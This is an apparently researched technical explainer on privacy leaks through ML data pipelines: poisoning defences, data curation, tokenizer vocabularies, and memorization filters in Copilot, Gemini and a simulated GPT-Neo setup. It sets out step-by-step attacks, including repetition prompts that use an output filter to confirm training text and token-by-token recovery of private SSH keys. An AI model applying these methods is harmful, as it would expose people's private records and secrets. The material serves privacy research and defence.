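Deduplication leaks information because it compares records. Poisoning defences also compare records, and data curation compares public records with private ones. A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often each string occurs in the training text, so a single source that repeats an unusual string can change the vocabulary.

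### Poisoning defences that look for similar records

An attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in a model usually adds many training records that share a feature, such as a small pattern in the corner of each picture. Many defences therefore search for groups of suspiciously similar records and remove them or reduce their influence. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this often amounts to deduplication. Nicholas Carlini's defence for models trained on partly unlabelled data, for example, sometimes flags near-duplicates by mistake, so the attack on deduplication works against it unchanged.

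The leak differs slightly in federated learning, where each client sends an update, a list of changes to the shared model's weights. An attacker could register many fake clients that all push the model the same way. A standard defence, FoolsGold, relies on fake clients' updates resembling each other more than honest clients' updates do. It adds up each client's updates over time and computes the cosine similarity between the totals. The more a client's total resembles another client's, the less its updates count.

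Debenedetti and colleagues use this to find out whether a particular client is taking part:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's, for example public photographs of the same person. The attacker doesn't need any of the target's own records.
2. The attacker joins as a client and trains on these data.
3. If the target is taking part, the two clients' updates look alike and FoolsGold shrinks both, so the shared model learns almost nothing from the attacker's data. If the target is absent, the attacker's updates count in full.
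4. The attacker compares the shared model's loss on these data before and after joining. If the loss has not fallen, the target is probably taking part.

The researchers tested this with five clients, each holding 90 photographs, mostly of one person. The attacker joined in round 20 with 50 other photographs of the target person. Comparing the average loss over the 15 rounds before and after joining gave the right answer 85% of the time. Judging the target's presence from the loss alone, without the side channel, was right only 67.5% of the time, even with the unrealistic advantage of a threshold set using the test results.

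The gap is large, but the experiment covered only two target people, with ten repetitions each, and measured average accuracy, which can hide a high false-positive rate. In a federation of thousands of phones, the attacker's updates might also resemble those of someone other than the target, such as a relative with photographs of the same person. The attack also makes the shared model learn less from the target's data, because FoolsGold shrinks the target's updates along with the attacker's.

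Activation clustering, a defence for ordinary training, begins by training a first model on all the data. It groups the records by the numbers they produce in one of the model's last layers and removes any group with fewer than T members, on the assumption that poisoned records form small groups of their own. An attacker can exploit this by planting T − 1 copies of a target record. If T is 11, the ten copies are one short of the limit and the defence removes them. If the target is also in the data, the group has eleven members and stays. (Debenedetti and colleagues describe this the other way round, with the group removed when the target is present, which doesn't fit the rule they give. The attack works either way, because the outcome depends on the eleventh member.)

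However, other records can end up in the same group. If the group has exactly ten records, the target is absent, but a group of eleven or more may contain the target or a similar picture. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 50 targets, the attack was therefore always right when it declared a target absent, but only 70% of the targets it declared members were actually members. Since about half of the targets were members and the attack missed none of them, it must have wrongly declared about 43% of the non-members to be members.

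Even this result probably overstates how well the attack would work in practice. The researchers read the group sizes directly, but a real attacker would have to infer from the finished model whether the copies had survived. They also divided the data into 600 groups, to represent a defence that catches much smaller attacks than existing implementations do. With fewer, larger groups, unrelated pictures would fill the target's group more often.

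### Private data as a guide to public data

A hospital with too few tissue pictures to train a good model could instead use them to choose training data from millions of public pictures. The model may still reveal information about the hospital's pictures, even though it never trained on them.

*Curation Leaks* tests this assumption with a public pool of 12.8 million captioned web images and six "private" datasets, which include everyday photographs, satellite images and tissue samples. The attacker knows the pool and the curation method, and has a list of candidate records, some of which the developer used to guide the curation.

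The study covers two ways of scoring a public picture x. Nearest-neighbour scoring compares embeddings φ and takes the similarity to the closest private picture t:

s(x) = max over t of cos(φ(x), φ(t)).

The other method, TRAK, works with gradients, which describe how a training example would push the model's weights. TRAK compresses the gradients and uses them to estimate how much training on x would help the model with each private picture. It then averages the estimates over all n private pictures:

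s(x) = (1/n) · Σₜ Φ(x) · Gₜ,

where Φ(x) comes from the gradient of the public picture and Gₜ from that of the private one. With either method, the developer trains on the highest-scoring pictures.

Developers sometimes publish the scores, and nearest-neighbour scores are easy to reverse. Suppose a public picture has a score of 0.83, and its similarity to three candidates is 0.91, 0.83 and 0.60. The first candidate can't have been in the private set, because the score would then have been at least 0.91. The second was almost certainly in the set, because some private picture produced exactly 0.83. The score doesn't show whether the third was in the set. The attacker repeats this for every picture in the pool and adds up the evidence for and against each candidate. According to *Curation Leaks*, this recovers as much as an ideal attacker could learn from the scores.

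Many private records never affect a score, because they are not the closest match for any public picture. This was true of 34% of the records in STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, and 98% of those in PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images. Most web pictures look nothing like tissue, so a few tissue images are probably the closest match for nearly all of them. The other tissue images are safe from this attack, but they also had no effect on which pictures were selected.

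*Curation Leaks* reports results for TRAK scores that seem to conflict. In its main comparison, the attacks did hardly better than chance, which it attributes to the averaging. But in a test with 1,000 private records from CIFAR-10, an attack on the scores found every member at a false-positive rate of 1%. In another test, with nearly 24,000 private records, the AUC was about 0.94.

The length of the compressed gradients explains at least part of this. Each TRAK score is an average of contributions that the attacker can calculate, so it gives one linear equation whose unknowns are the candidates' memberships. The gradients in the study had 32,768 entries, which allows up to 32,768 independent equations. When the researchers instead compared each public picture with the average of the private image embeddings, which have only 768 entries, the attack found 1.6% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared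 with 98.4% under nearest-neighbour scoring. Averaging therefore hides individual records well only if it combines many of them into few numbers. Adding random noise during scoring also reduces the leak.

### From the selected pictures to the finished model

If the developer publishes only the selected pictures, the attacker no longer has exact scores but can still infer which candidates are in the private set. The attacker runs the nearest-neighbour curation with all candidates as the private set and compares the result with the real selection. Each picture that appears only in the attacker's selection counts as a vote against its closest candidate, and each picture that appears only in the real selection counts as a vote for its closest candidate. The attacker drops the candidates with negative totals and repeats the process with the rest. After about ten rounds, this recovered all the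 private records that influenced the scores.

An attacker who can only query the finished model has to plant pictures in the public pool beforehand. To test whether the guiding set contains a given private picture, the attacker finds a public picture that is close to it and far from the other candidates, and adds it to the pool with an absurd caption, such as "ratatouille" for a picture of an aeroplane. Nearest-neighbour scoring ignores captions, so if the private picture is in the guiding set, the planted one gets a high score and enters the training data. The model then learns a slight association between such pictures and ratatouille. Five planted pictures left a measurable trace even among a million training pictures.

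TRAK takes captions into account and gives mislabelled pictures low scores. The attacker therefore plants a copy of the private picture with a correct caption plus an odd addition, as in "an image of an airplane and ratatouille". This keeps the score high and still leaves a trace in the model.

The attack on models curated with nearest-neighbour scoring reached its highest TPR, 21.4% at an FPR of 1%, on satellite images with a private set of 100. If those 100 were hidden among 10,000 candidates, the attack would correctly identify about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others. With TRAK, the attack worked better than this on small private sets but weakened quickly as they grew, because each of the n private records contributes only 1/n of the average. The hospital turned to curation because it had so few pictures, so it would be more exposed to the TRAK attack than an organisation with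 a larger private set.

These figures assume the attacker can always read the trace. Training a large model for every test would have cost too much, so the main experiments recorded only whether the curation step had selected the planted pictures, and the researchers checked the traces in a limited set of models. In practice, variation between trained models would add errors, and this variation was larger for the TRAK captions.

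### Removing the most exposed records

Nearest-neighbour curation exposes some records much more than others, but removing the most exposed ones can leave the rest more exposed. *Curation Leaks* tested this with 5,000 private pictures from CIFAR-10. Removing the 5% that the attack identified most reliably made the attack clearly more successful on the pictures that remained. Removing 5% at random made little difference.

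This happens because every public picture has some closest private picture. The most exposed 5% of private pictures determined the scores of 31% of the pool. Once they were gone, other private pictures became the closest matches and influenced those scores instead. Removing them made more than 80% of the private pictures more vulnerable, and exposed 1.8% that had previously had no influence. This is called the privacy onion effect, a name from earlier work on memorisation in ordinary models, because removing one layer of vulnerable records exposes the next.

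TRAK showed no such effect. The attack's AUC was 0.940 after removing the most vulnerable records and 0.944 after removing random ones. Both were slightly higher than on the full set, because the private set was smaller and each remaining record had more weight in the average.

### How rare strings get into a vocabulary

Most language models use tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, which in English text are mostly single letters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Frequent strings like "the" become tokens early. The last merges add much rarer strings, so a string can become a token if a single source repeats it often enough.

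GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", which are Reddit usernames. These names were already public, but a tokenizer built from medical records could turn a patient's name into a token.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) also uses the order of the merges to estimate how much of the training text was in each language or of each type. The attacker counts pairs in samples of each category and looks for the mixture that best explains the merges. The researchers tested this on tokenizers trained on 10 gigabytes of text with known mixtures of 5 to 112 categories. The method estimates broad proportions and doesn't reveal whether a particular source was included.

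### Recovering a secret vocabulary

Some companies have kept their tokenizer vocabularies secret. Debenedetti and colleagues show that an attacker can recover a vocabulary by exploiting the limit on input length, because a system that drops excess text reveals how many tokens the text took up.

The attacker sends "My favorite color is red", then some padding, then "My favorite color is". If the whole input fits within the model's limit, the model answers "red". If the padding is too long, the system cuts off the first sentence and the model has to guess.

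To test whether a string is a single token, the attacker repeats it a number of times equal to three quarters of the token limit, which is 768 times for GPT-2's limit of 1,024. If the string is one token, the copies take up 768 tokens and "red" is still in the model's input. If it is two tokens, the copies take up 1,536 tokens and the first sentence is lost.

BPE builds every token by joining two shorter ones, so the attacker can rebuild the vocabulary from the bottom up. The attacker starts with the single bytes, tests every combination of two known tokens, adds those that are tokens, and repeats. Recovering GPT-2's whole vocabulary this way took 819,869,857 queries, which would be about three months at 100 queries a second.

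Finding out how a tokenizer splits a particular text takes far fewer queries, because the attacker only needs to test combinations that occur in that text. This took about 30,000 queries per megabyte of Wikipedia text. A nine-letter name like "Lindqvist" contains only 36 strings of two or more letters, so a few dozen queries would show whether the name had become a token.

The method only works on systems that silently drop the oldest text. It has also become more expensive, since many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens and each query has to fill most of that space. But attackers often no longer need it, because OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others have published tokenizers, partly so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for.

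### Was this website in the training text?

An attacker can use a tokenizer's published vocabulary to test whether a given source was in its training text. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) were the first to study this, in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. Their attacks test for a whole dataset, such as all the pages of one website. They also argue that tokenizers allow more reliable experiments than language models do. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model with and without a given source, but Tong, Du and colleagues trained a tokenizer with a 200,000-token vocabulary in about a minute and a half.

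They took 1.68 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4 and trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites. Many tests on language models have been spoiled because members and non-members could be told apart by their words, so the researchers checked for this flaw with a classifier that used only the words. Its AUC was 0.513, close to guessing.

Their best attack, Vocabulary Overlap, adapts the idea of shadow models:

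1. The attacker trains 96 shadow tokenizers on similar text, some with the website in question and some without.
2. The attacker discards every token that occurs in both groups, which leaves tokens that appeared only with the site or only without it.
3. The attacker measures how much the target vocabulary overlaps with what is left of each shadow vocabulary.
4. If the overlap is clearly greater with the tokenizers that included the site, the attacker declares the site a member.

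Another attack, Frequency Estimation, needs less computation because it uses only one shadow tokenizer. For each of the later tokens in the target vocabulary, the attacker estimates what share of its occurrences come from the website and multiplies this by a measure of how rare the token is. The attacker uses the highest product as evidence of membership. If a rare token occurs almost only on one site, its presence in the vocabulary is hard to explain unless that site was in the training text.

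With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, Vocabulary Overlap found 34.6% of member sites at an FPR of 1%, and Frequency Estimation found 27.9%. Both did worse with smaller vocabularies, which have less room for rare strings. Developers have been moving to larger vocabularies to improve their models, but this also makes the attacks more effective. Larger sites were also easier to detect. For sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, Vocabulary Overlap had a TPR of 62.5%, though the published percentages suggest this group contained only about 80 member sites.

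Tong and colleagues also report a TPR of nearly 10% at an FPR of 0.01%. Their test had only about 2,000 non-member sites, so a single false alarm would give an FPR of 0.05%. The attack therefore found nearly a tenth of the members with no false alarms, but the test was too small to establish a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

An attack on whole websites reveals little about any one person, unless the site is a personal blog. But the researchers also planted an artificial five-letter string 40 times in a single document and detected that document every time. A patient's name could easily occur 40 times in a long medical file, but most names, unlike the planted string, also occur elsewhere, which makes them weaker evidence.

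The attacks also worked when the attacker's text came from a different collection than the target's training data. With shadow tokenizers trained on C4 and a target trained on The Pile, Vocabulary Overlap had an AUC of 0.757, almost as high as before, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell to 21%.

### Why the rare tokens matter

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, ask which part of a tokenizer's vocabulary reveals a source of its training text. In their simplified model, a string becomes a token if it occurs at least a certain number of times in that text.

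Suppose a string must occur 60 times in the training text to become a token, and a username occurs 50 times on one website and 20 times everywhere else. Including the site raises the total from 20 to 70, which is enough to make the name a token. If the name is in the vocabulary, the site was almost certainly in the training text. A word that occurs 10,000 times elsewhere becomes a token in either case, so its presence is not evidence that the site was included. The best evidence therefore comes from strings that are frequent on the site and rare everywhere else.

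In this model, the order of the merges adds almost no information once the attacker knows which tokens exist, because one website hardly changes the ranking of common strings. An earlier attack by Tong and colleagues that compared merge orders likewise did no better than guessing. Merge order can still reveal the broad proportions of the training data, because these affect the counts of many common strings at once.

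Jain and colleagues used this idea in an attack called RTAM-Fusion. The attacker splits the website's text with the target tokenizer and measures what share of the resulting tokens are rare, meaning that few shadow tokenizers have them. The attacker then uses shadow tokenizers trained without the site to estimate the share expected if the site had not been in the training text, and subtracts it. The final score combines several such measures of rarity. The attack needs 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers, compared with 96 for Vocabulary Overlap.

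| Vocabulary size | Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Frequency Estimation | 0.610 | 21.3% |
| 80,000 | Vocabulary Overlap | 0.693 | 26.8% |
| 80,000 | RTAM-Fusion | 0.750 | 23.5% |
| 200,000 | Frequency Estimation | 0.740 | 27.9% |
| 200,000 | Vocabulary Overlap | 0.771 | 34.6% |
| 200,000 | RTAM-Fusion | 0.875 | 36.8% |

RTAM-Fusion ranks sites better overall, but at a low false-positive rate it is only slightly ahead with the largest vocabulary and behind with the smallest. The comparison is also not quite direct, because Jain and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark and took the figures for the older attacks from the earlier study. They reran only the simplest of those attacks and got a result similar to the published one.

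Nobody has tested these attacks on a commercial tokenizer with known training data, because companies don't disclose the data. Tong and colleagues show that their tokenizers compress text about as well as commercial ones, and that commercial vocabularies differ a lot from each other. Neither finding proves that the attacks would work on commercial tokenizers, since vocabularies can also differ because of the mix of languages or how developers clean the text.

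The threshold model suggests a reason for doubt. In the experiments, some tokens in the largest vocabularies occurred fewer than 32 times in the training text, so a single website could easily determine whether such a token was included. If a company builds its tokenizer from much more text, the threshold will be higher and most websites will be too small to have this effect. The Reddit names in GPT-2's vocabulary show that real tokenizers do pick up such strings, but those names belonged to unusually prolific sources.

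A positive result may also reveal less about the language model than it seems to, because some developers use another developer's tokenizer. ChatGLM, for example, uses one from OpenAI, so an attack on that tokenizer would reveal something about OpenAI's data rather than ChatGLM's training data.

### Attempts to clean up a vocabulary

The obvious defence is to delete rare tokens after training. When Tong and colleagues removed all tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times, the AUC of Vocabulary Overlap at 200,000 tokens fell from 0.771 to 0.717. The tokenizer became only slightly less efficient, with the average token covering 5.000 bytes of Wikipedia text instead of 5.025. But the AUC for the larger websites was still 0.797.

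Jain and colleagues tested defences against attackers who know about them and adapt. Deleting the tokens most typical of member sites reduced the AUC of the original RTAM-Fusion to 0.548, but an adapted attack raised it to 0.694. The adapted attack works because text from a site that relied on a deleted token splits into more pieces than expected, which is a sign of membership. Deleting every token with fewer than 256 occurrences did better, with an AUC of 0.591, but it removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens.

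Other defences change how the vocabulary is built. Choosing merges partly at random left the AUC at about 0.71 regardless of the amount of randomness, as would be expected if the order of merges carries little of the signal. Limiting how much each website can contribute to the counts gave an AUC of 0.523, close to chance, with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, but 0.725 with 200,000. The researchers did not test tokenizers trained with differential privacy, which would add noise to the counts while the algorithm chooses its tokens.

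## How can a filter that blocks training text reveal that text?

Models trained on deduplicated data still memorise some passages, so a developer may add a memorisation filter to stop them from printing those passages word for word. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes an efficient way to do this, but anyone who can query the model can learn about the training text from what the filter blocks.

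### Checking every token

The simplest filter checks the model's finished answer against the training data and, if it finds a match, makes the model generate another. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and point out two weaknesses. If the model assigns very high probability to a memorised passage, it produces the same passage on every attempt and the user gets no answer. If an answer begins with copied text but then departs from the original, the filter lets it through because the answer as a whole doesn't match anything in the training data.

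Their alternative, memorization-free decoding, checks the text while the model writes it. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one. Before the token appears, the filter checks whether it and the k − 1 tokens before it, some of which may come from the user's prompt, form a run that occurs in the training data. If they do, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The model can therefore never complete a run of k tokens that is in the data.

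If k is too small, the filter blocks ordinary phrases, and if it is too large, memorised passages get through. Ippolito and colleagues set k to ten tokens, which they call very conservative because some common phrases are that long.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text each time the model generates a token would be far too slow, so developers use a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether something is in a set. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run of tokens, the developer feeds it to several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, the system computes its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the run is not in the set. If all are 1, the run is probably in the set, but other runs may have set the same bits by coincidence.

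A Bloom filter therefore never misses a run that is in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't. Using more memory makes these errors rarer. With ten bits per entry and seven hash functions, for example, the filter wrongly reports about 0.8% of absent runs.

For The Pile, which is about 800 gigabytes, a filter containing every ten-token run would take up 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues cut this to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out rare runs, reasoning that models mostly memorise text that occurs many times. The filter in their experiments held only runs that occurred at least ten times. Leaving out rare runs was meant to save storage, but it also affects how much the filter can leak.

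### How a block points to the blocked text

Suppose a hospital's filter blocks any run of five tokens that appears in the hospital's letters, each word is one token, and one letter contains "Lindqvist was diagnosed with asthma". The model can write that Lindqvist was diagnosed with diabetes, gout or measles, but it can't write "asthma", the true diagnosis.

If the filter is exact, the system completes a run only when that run is not in the index, so a completion proves that the run is absent. Debenedetti and colleagues call this a perfect non-membership inference attack. An attacker who queries a standalone model has to infer absence from a high loss, which is good evidence but not proof.

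They compare the idea to impossible differential cryptanalysis, in which a code-breaker guesses something about the inside of a cipher, works out which outputs the guess would make impossible, and discards the guess if one of them appears.

It is harder to infer from a string's absence in the output that the string was in the training data. The word "asthma" may be missing because the filter blocked it or because the model gave another word a higher probability. Debenedetti and colleagues give one method for telling these cases apart when users can switch the filter off and another for when it is always on.

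If the attacker can switch the filter on and off, they can compare the same model's output with and without it. The attacker first turns the filter off, gives the model the beginning of the target text, and checks whether the model continues the text correctly. If it doesn't, the attacker tries a longer or shorter beginning. Once a beginning works, the attacker turns the filter on and sends the same prompt again.

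| Filter off | Filter on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues the target text | Same continuation | The text is not in the index |
| Model continues the target text | Different continuation or none | Part of the text is in the index |
| Model writes something else | Not needed | None, so try another beginning |

Debenedetti and colleagues say that the second result proves that the text was in the training data. This holds if the filter is ideal and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the model picks its tokens at random, the attacker has to repeat both queries enough times to rule out chance.

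When the filter is always on, the attacker makes the model so likely to output the target string that only the filter could prevent it. The prompt repeats "Lindqvist was diagnosed with asthma" many times and then stops after "Lindqvist was diagnosed with". Language models are good at continuing patterns, so any capable model will write "asthma" next. If it doesn't, the filter almost certainly blocked it. To test twenty possible diagnoses, the attacker needs about twenty prompts.

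This attack works even if the model has memorised nothing about Lindqvist, because the model only copies from the prompt and the information comes from the filter.

A Bloom filter sometimes blocks runs that aren't in its index, but a block is still good evidence that a run is there. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of absent runs, a block is about 100 times as likely for a run in the index as for one that isn't. Repeating the query gives the attacker no more evidence, because the same run always maps to the same bits. But a passage of 30 tokens contains 21 different runs of ten tokens, so the attacker can test several. The chance that the filter wrongly blocks three particular absent runs is about one in a million.

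Common phrases are a more serious source of error. A phrase like "this program is distributed in the hope that it will be" occurs in many files, so blocking it is no evidence that any particular file was in the training data. The attacker has to test passages that are unlikely to occur in other texts.

### Dating Copilot's data

Debenedetti and colleagues tried the attack on GitHub Copilot. According to GitHub's November 2022 post *Preview*, users had been able since June of that year to switch on or off a filter that blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters matching public code, ignoring whitespace.

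The researchers wanted to know when GitHub had collected the model's training data. They chose tqdm, a popular software library, because its frequent changes provide many dated pieces of code. They randomly sampled these changes, known as commits, from those whose code was still in the latest version, and ran the membership test on each.

With the filter on, Copilot could generate the new code from every sampled commit made after October 2021. The researchers concluded that this code was not in the training data, and that the data probably ended in October 2021. The results for earlier commits contained several errors. The researchers also note that other OpenAI models of the time, such as text-davinci-003, had the same cutoff, which supports the date because Copilot ran on an OpenAI model.

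Copilot could write the newer code with the filter on, so dating the data did not depend on being able to turn the filter off. The researchers expect the attack to work on less active projects too, although fewer commits would give a less precise date.

The experiment matters more as evidence that the attack can work on a commercial product, since the date is hardly sensitive and the code was public. The researchers suspected that the filter used approximate matching, which would block some code that only resembled indexed code. A block would then be weaker evidence that the code was indexed, but code that got through would still be equally strong evidence that it wasn't, because a filter that catches near-copies should also catch exact ones.

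### Recovering keys that the model had never seen

The second experiment was an attempt to recover unknown text. If an attacker knows the beginning of a secret and can test every possible next token, the filter's response will reveal the right one. The attacker adds that token to the known text and repeats the process for the next.

Debenedetti and colleagues simulated this with GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models trained on The Pile. They built a Bloom filter, which was always on, from all the 20-token runs in the training data. They also added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys to the filter without training the models on them. These keys are secret files that let their owners log in to other computers. Each contained 512 bytes in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols.

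The attack on one key goes as follows:

1. The attacker starts with the header "BEGIN OPENSSH PRIVATE KEY", which is the same for every such file.
2. For a possible next token, the attacker prompts the model with many copies of the known text plus that token, followed by the known text alone.
3. If the model writes the token, the filter allowed it, so it is wrong. If the model fails to write it, the token becomes a candidate.
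4. The attacker adds a candidate to the known text and repeats the process. If no token seems to fit any more, the attacker goes back and tries another candidate.

Guessing a key one token at a time replaces an infeasibly large search over whole keys with a long series of small searches. Vaudenay's attack on padding is similarly fast because it confirms each byte before moving to the next.

The test for a single token was right more than 99.9% of the time, but this was not accurate enough. More than 10,000 tokens can come next in Base64 text, so an error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten false candidates at every step. Each could have about ten false continuations of its own, and the search would keep branching.

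The errors occurred when the model failed to write a token that the filter allowed and the prompt strongly suggested. The researchers therefore measured how often each token occurs in ten terabytes of random Base64 data and searched the common ones first. For example, "Q" is far more frequent than "omanip".

With this improvement, the attack recovered 90.3% of the keys from the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, using an average of 376,000 queries. It recovered 90.0% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using an average of 338,000, and 89.8% from one with 2.7 billion, using an average of 344,000. If a token covers about two characters, the attack used roughly a thousand queries per token, about a tenth of the number needed to try every token.

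The success rate was almost the same for all three models, which is consistent with the model contributing only its ability to copy. An attacker who queried the standalone models could not have recovered any of these keys, because the models had not been trained on them.

The attack depends on the known header. A filter for 20-token runs can't block anything until the attacker has 19 correct tokens to put before the first guess. Private keys are convenient targets because OpenSSH files also encode a fixed format label at the start of the key itself. Someone's unpublished diary would be much harder to recover, because the attacker would first have to know a sentence from it. Because all keys share the header, an attacker who knows nothing else can't choose whose keys the search finds.

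The experiment also assumes a filter that holds every run, however rare. The smaller filter that Ippolito and colleagues tested held only runs that occurred at least ten times, so it would not have contained a key that appeared once in the training data, and this attack would not have found the key.

### The index and the training data

Both experiments treat the filter's index as a copy of the training data. The researchers ensured that the index covered the training data in the simulation, but had to assume that it did for Copilot. They describe Copilot's filter as the only widely deployed one they knew of that matches against the whole training corpus.

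When GitHub (2023) announced an updated filter, however, it said that Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public code on GitHub.com. According to GitHub's current documentation, the company refreshes this index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere.

An index like this can contain code the model never trained on, such as a project published last month. It can also be missing code the model did train on, if the owner has since deleted it. The attack would then reveal when GitHub last refreshed the index, and the training data could be much older or, in principle, newer.

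The tqdm experiment may therefore have dated only the filter's index, not the training data. The study appeared in 2023. If GitHub had been refreshing the index every few months at the time, the cutoff should have been much later than October 2021. The older filter therefore probably used a fixed snapshot, which may well have been the training data. But GitHub's 2022 description mentions only "public code", so the main reason to believe that the date also applies to the training data is that it agrees with the cutoffs of other OpenAI models.

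Microsoft's cloud service Azure includes a detector for code copied from GitHub, and Microsoft warns that the detector's index stops at April 6, 2023. Someone who ran the tqdm experiment on this detector would find a cutoff in April 2023, whichever model had written the code.

A public index also makes a match much less revealing, since anyone can search public code. The exception is code that was public only briefly, because GitHub says the search may return matches to code that its owner has deleted since the last refresh. If a developer accidentally publishes a private key and removes it an hour later, an attacker could still use the filter to confirm the key for several months, provided GitHub built the index during that hour. The attacker would need to know enough of the surrounding code to fill the 150 characters, and would have to get Copilot to suggest the rest.

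A block shows that the index contains a copy of the text, but it rarely identifies the source, even if the index matches the training data exactly. GitHub reports that matching suggestions often occur in dozens or hundreds of repositories.

### When is a text "in" the training data?

Whether non-membership inference is "perfect" also depends on how membership is defined. For an exact filter, a text is in the data if the data contain the same run of k tokens. As with exact deduplication, changing a few tokens is enough to hide a copy that a human reader would recognise at once.

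Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how well such definitions match what a model can reproduce. They trained language models and collected 50-token sequences from the training data that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted all those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch.

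The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some of these sequences had near-copies elsewhere in the data, which the exact search had missed. Others shared shorter fragments with the remaining data, or followed a simple pattern such as counting, which a model can continue without having seen that sequence. When stricter deletion also removed passages that shared shorter runs with the sequences, the models completed about 1% of them.

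Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They built datasets that shared no run of n tokens with a target text, and models fine-tuned on them could still complete the text. One method was to train on many overlapping fragments, each shorter than n tokens. A memorization filter with k equal to n would let the model output the whole text, and an attacker would correctly conclude that no run of n tokens from the text was in the data, though it would be odd to conclude that the model had not been trained on the text.

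They argue that changing n or the similarity measure won't solve this, because any definition based on comparing strings ignores other information that the training process receives. For instance, only someone who had the full text could have produced the fragments.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker is looking for. The definition is adequate for random text such as a private key, because two identical runs of 20 tokens are practically never a coincidence and a near-copy of a key is useless. It works much less well for news articles, software licences and code, which people quote, adapt and reformat. The same work found a large overlap between the sequences that models complete and those in their training data, so a match is still good evidence in ordinary cases. The lack of a match is weaker evidence than the word "perfect" suggests, at least for someone who wants to know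 whether a developer used a particular article.

### What current products report

Several companies now tell users when an output matches existing text, mainly to help with copyright and licences. These messages often reveal more than the silent substitution in memorization-free decoding.

Copilot users can choose to block matching suggestions or to see them with references. A reference lists the repositories that contain the code and their licences, so it identifies possible sources as well as confirming a match. For suggestions in the editor, GitHub records references only when the user accepts a suggestion unchanged, and it doesn't check code that the user has written. An attacker who wants to know whether a passage is in the index therefore has to get the model to suggest it. GitHub says that fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code, but that matches are much more common in an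 empty or nearly empty file, where the model has little context. An attacker can easily create such a file.

Azure's Content Safety service removes this step. Its code detector accepts any code a customer submits and returns whether it found a match, along with the licence and the addresses of the source files. Microsoft intends the detector for language-model output, but a customer can submit code without using a model. A companion detector for other material, such as song lyrics, news articles and recipes, returns only true or false in Microsoft's sample response. Both are designed as membership tests, but they test for membership of Microsoft's index, which need not resemble any model's training data.

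The nearest thing to a signal about training data comes from Google. Developers who use its Gemini models through the company's programming interface receive a reason whenever the model stops writing, and one possible reason is RECITATION. Google's explanations of it vary:

- Google's *Generating content*, the technical reference, says only that the system flagged the content "for recitation reasons". It describes a separate citation field as covering passages "recited" from copyrighted material in the model's training data.
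- Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains that the output "may resemble certain data", and advises developers to make the prompt more unusual and the model's choices more random.
- The list of error codes from Google attributes the block to "copyright or recitation restrictions".
- In its cloud documentation, Google refers to "unauthorized citations".

Only the citation field mentions training data, and none of these descriptions specifies what Google compares the output with. It could be the full training set, a selection of copyrighted works, or an index of the web.

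Gemini's separate RECITATION label would help an attacker, whatever the index contains, because it shows which check stopped the answer. In the attack on GPT-Neo, the researchers had to infer from a missing token that the filter had fired, and their errors arose when the model had failed for some other reason. Gemini has other stop reasons for safety blocks, personal information and forbidden terms. A block on a forbidden term reveals something about the developer's list, which is a different kind of leak.

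Google's coding assistant has similar features. It gives a citation when it quotes at length from another source, such as open-source code, according to *How Gemini Code Assist works*. The Japanese version of the page, *Gemini Code Assist の仕組み*, mentions a setting that stops the assistant from suggesting code that matches cited sources, which is the kind of switch the first attack needs.

Complaints from developers suggest that Gemini's check also applies to text the model copies from its prompt. In the forum post *finishReason*, the developer of a legal assistant reports frequent RECITATION stops on contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded themselves. According to *Encountering the finishReason*, the same problem occurred during text extraction from documents to which the company had the rights, and some of the interrupted answers came with a link to the same text on the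 web. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee reports a sudden series of errors on documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website after processing about 24,000 files.

If these reports are accurate, the repetition attack might work on Gemini, since the attack relies on a filter that checks text the user has supplied. But the reports are anecdotes without controls. Leases and court reports are full of standard wording, and the documents in the other two cases were at least partly available online, so the blocks don't show that any private document was in Google's training data.

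Debenedetti and colleagues measured membership leakage on Copilot's older filter and on one they simulated, but not on Gemini or Azure, whose official pages don't give the error rates needed to estimate it. A researcher could start by asking Gemini to copy passages published online shortly before and shortly after a model's stated training cutoff, then comparing how often each group triggers a RECITATION stop. A sharp drop at the cutoff would suggest that the index follows the training data, as the tqdm commits suggested for Copilot. If the rates stayed the same, the index would probably be independent of the model.

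### Reducing the leak

Rate limits help most against the extraction of long secrets. At one query per second, 340,000 queries take about four days. At 1,000 queries a day, they take almost a year, though an attacker with many accounts could divide the work. Rate limits do little against membership inference, because it needs too few queries for any practical limit to prevent. Testing one passage takes a handful of queries, and finding out which of twenty diagnoses is in a letter takes about twenty.

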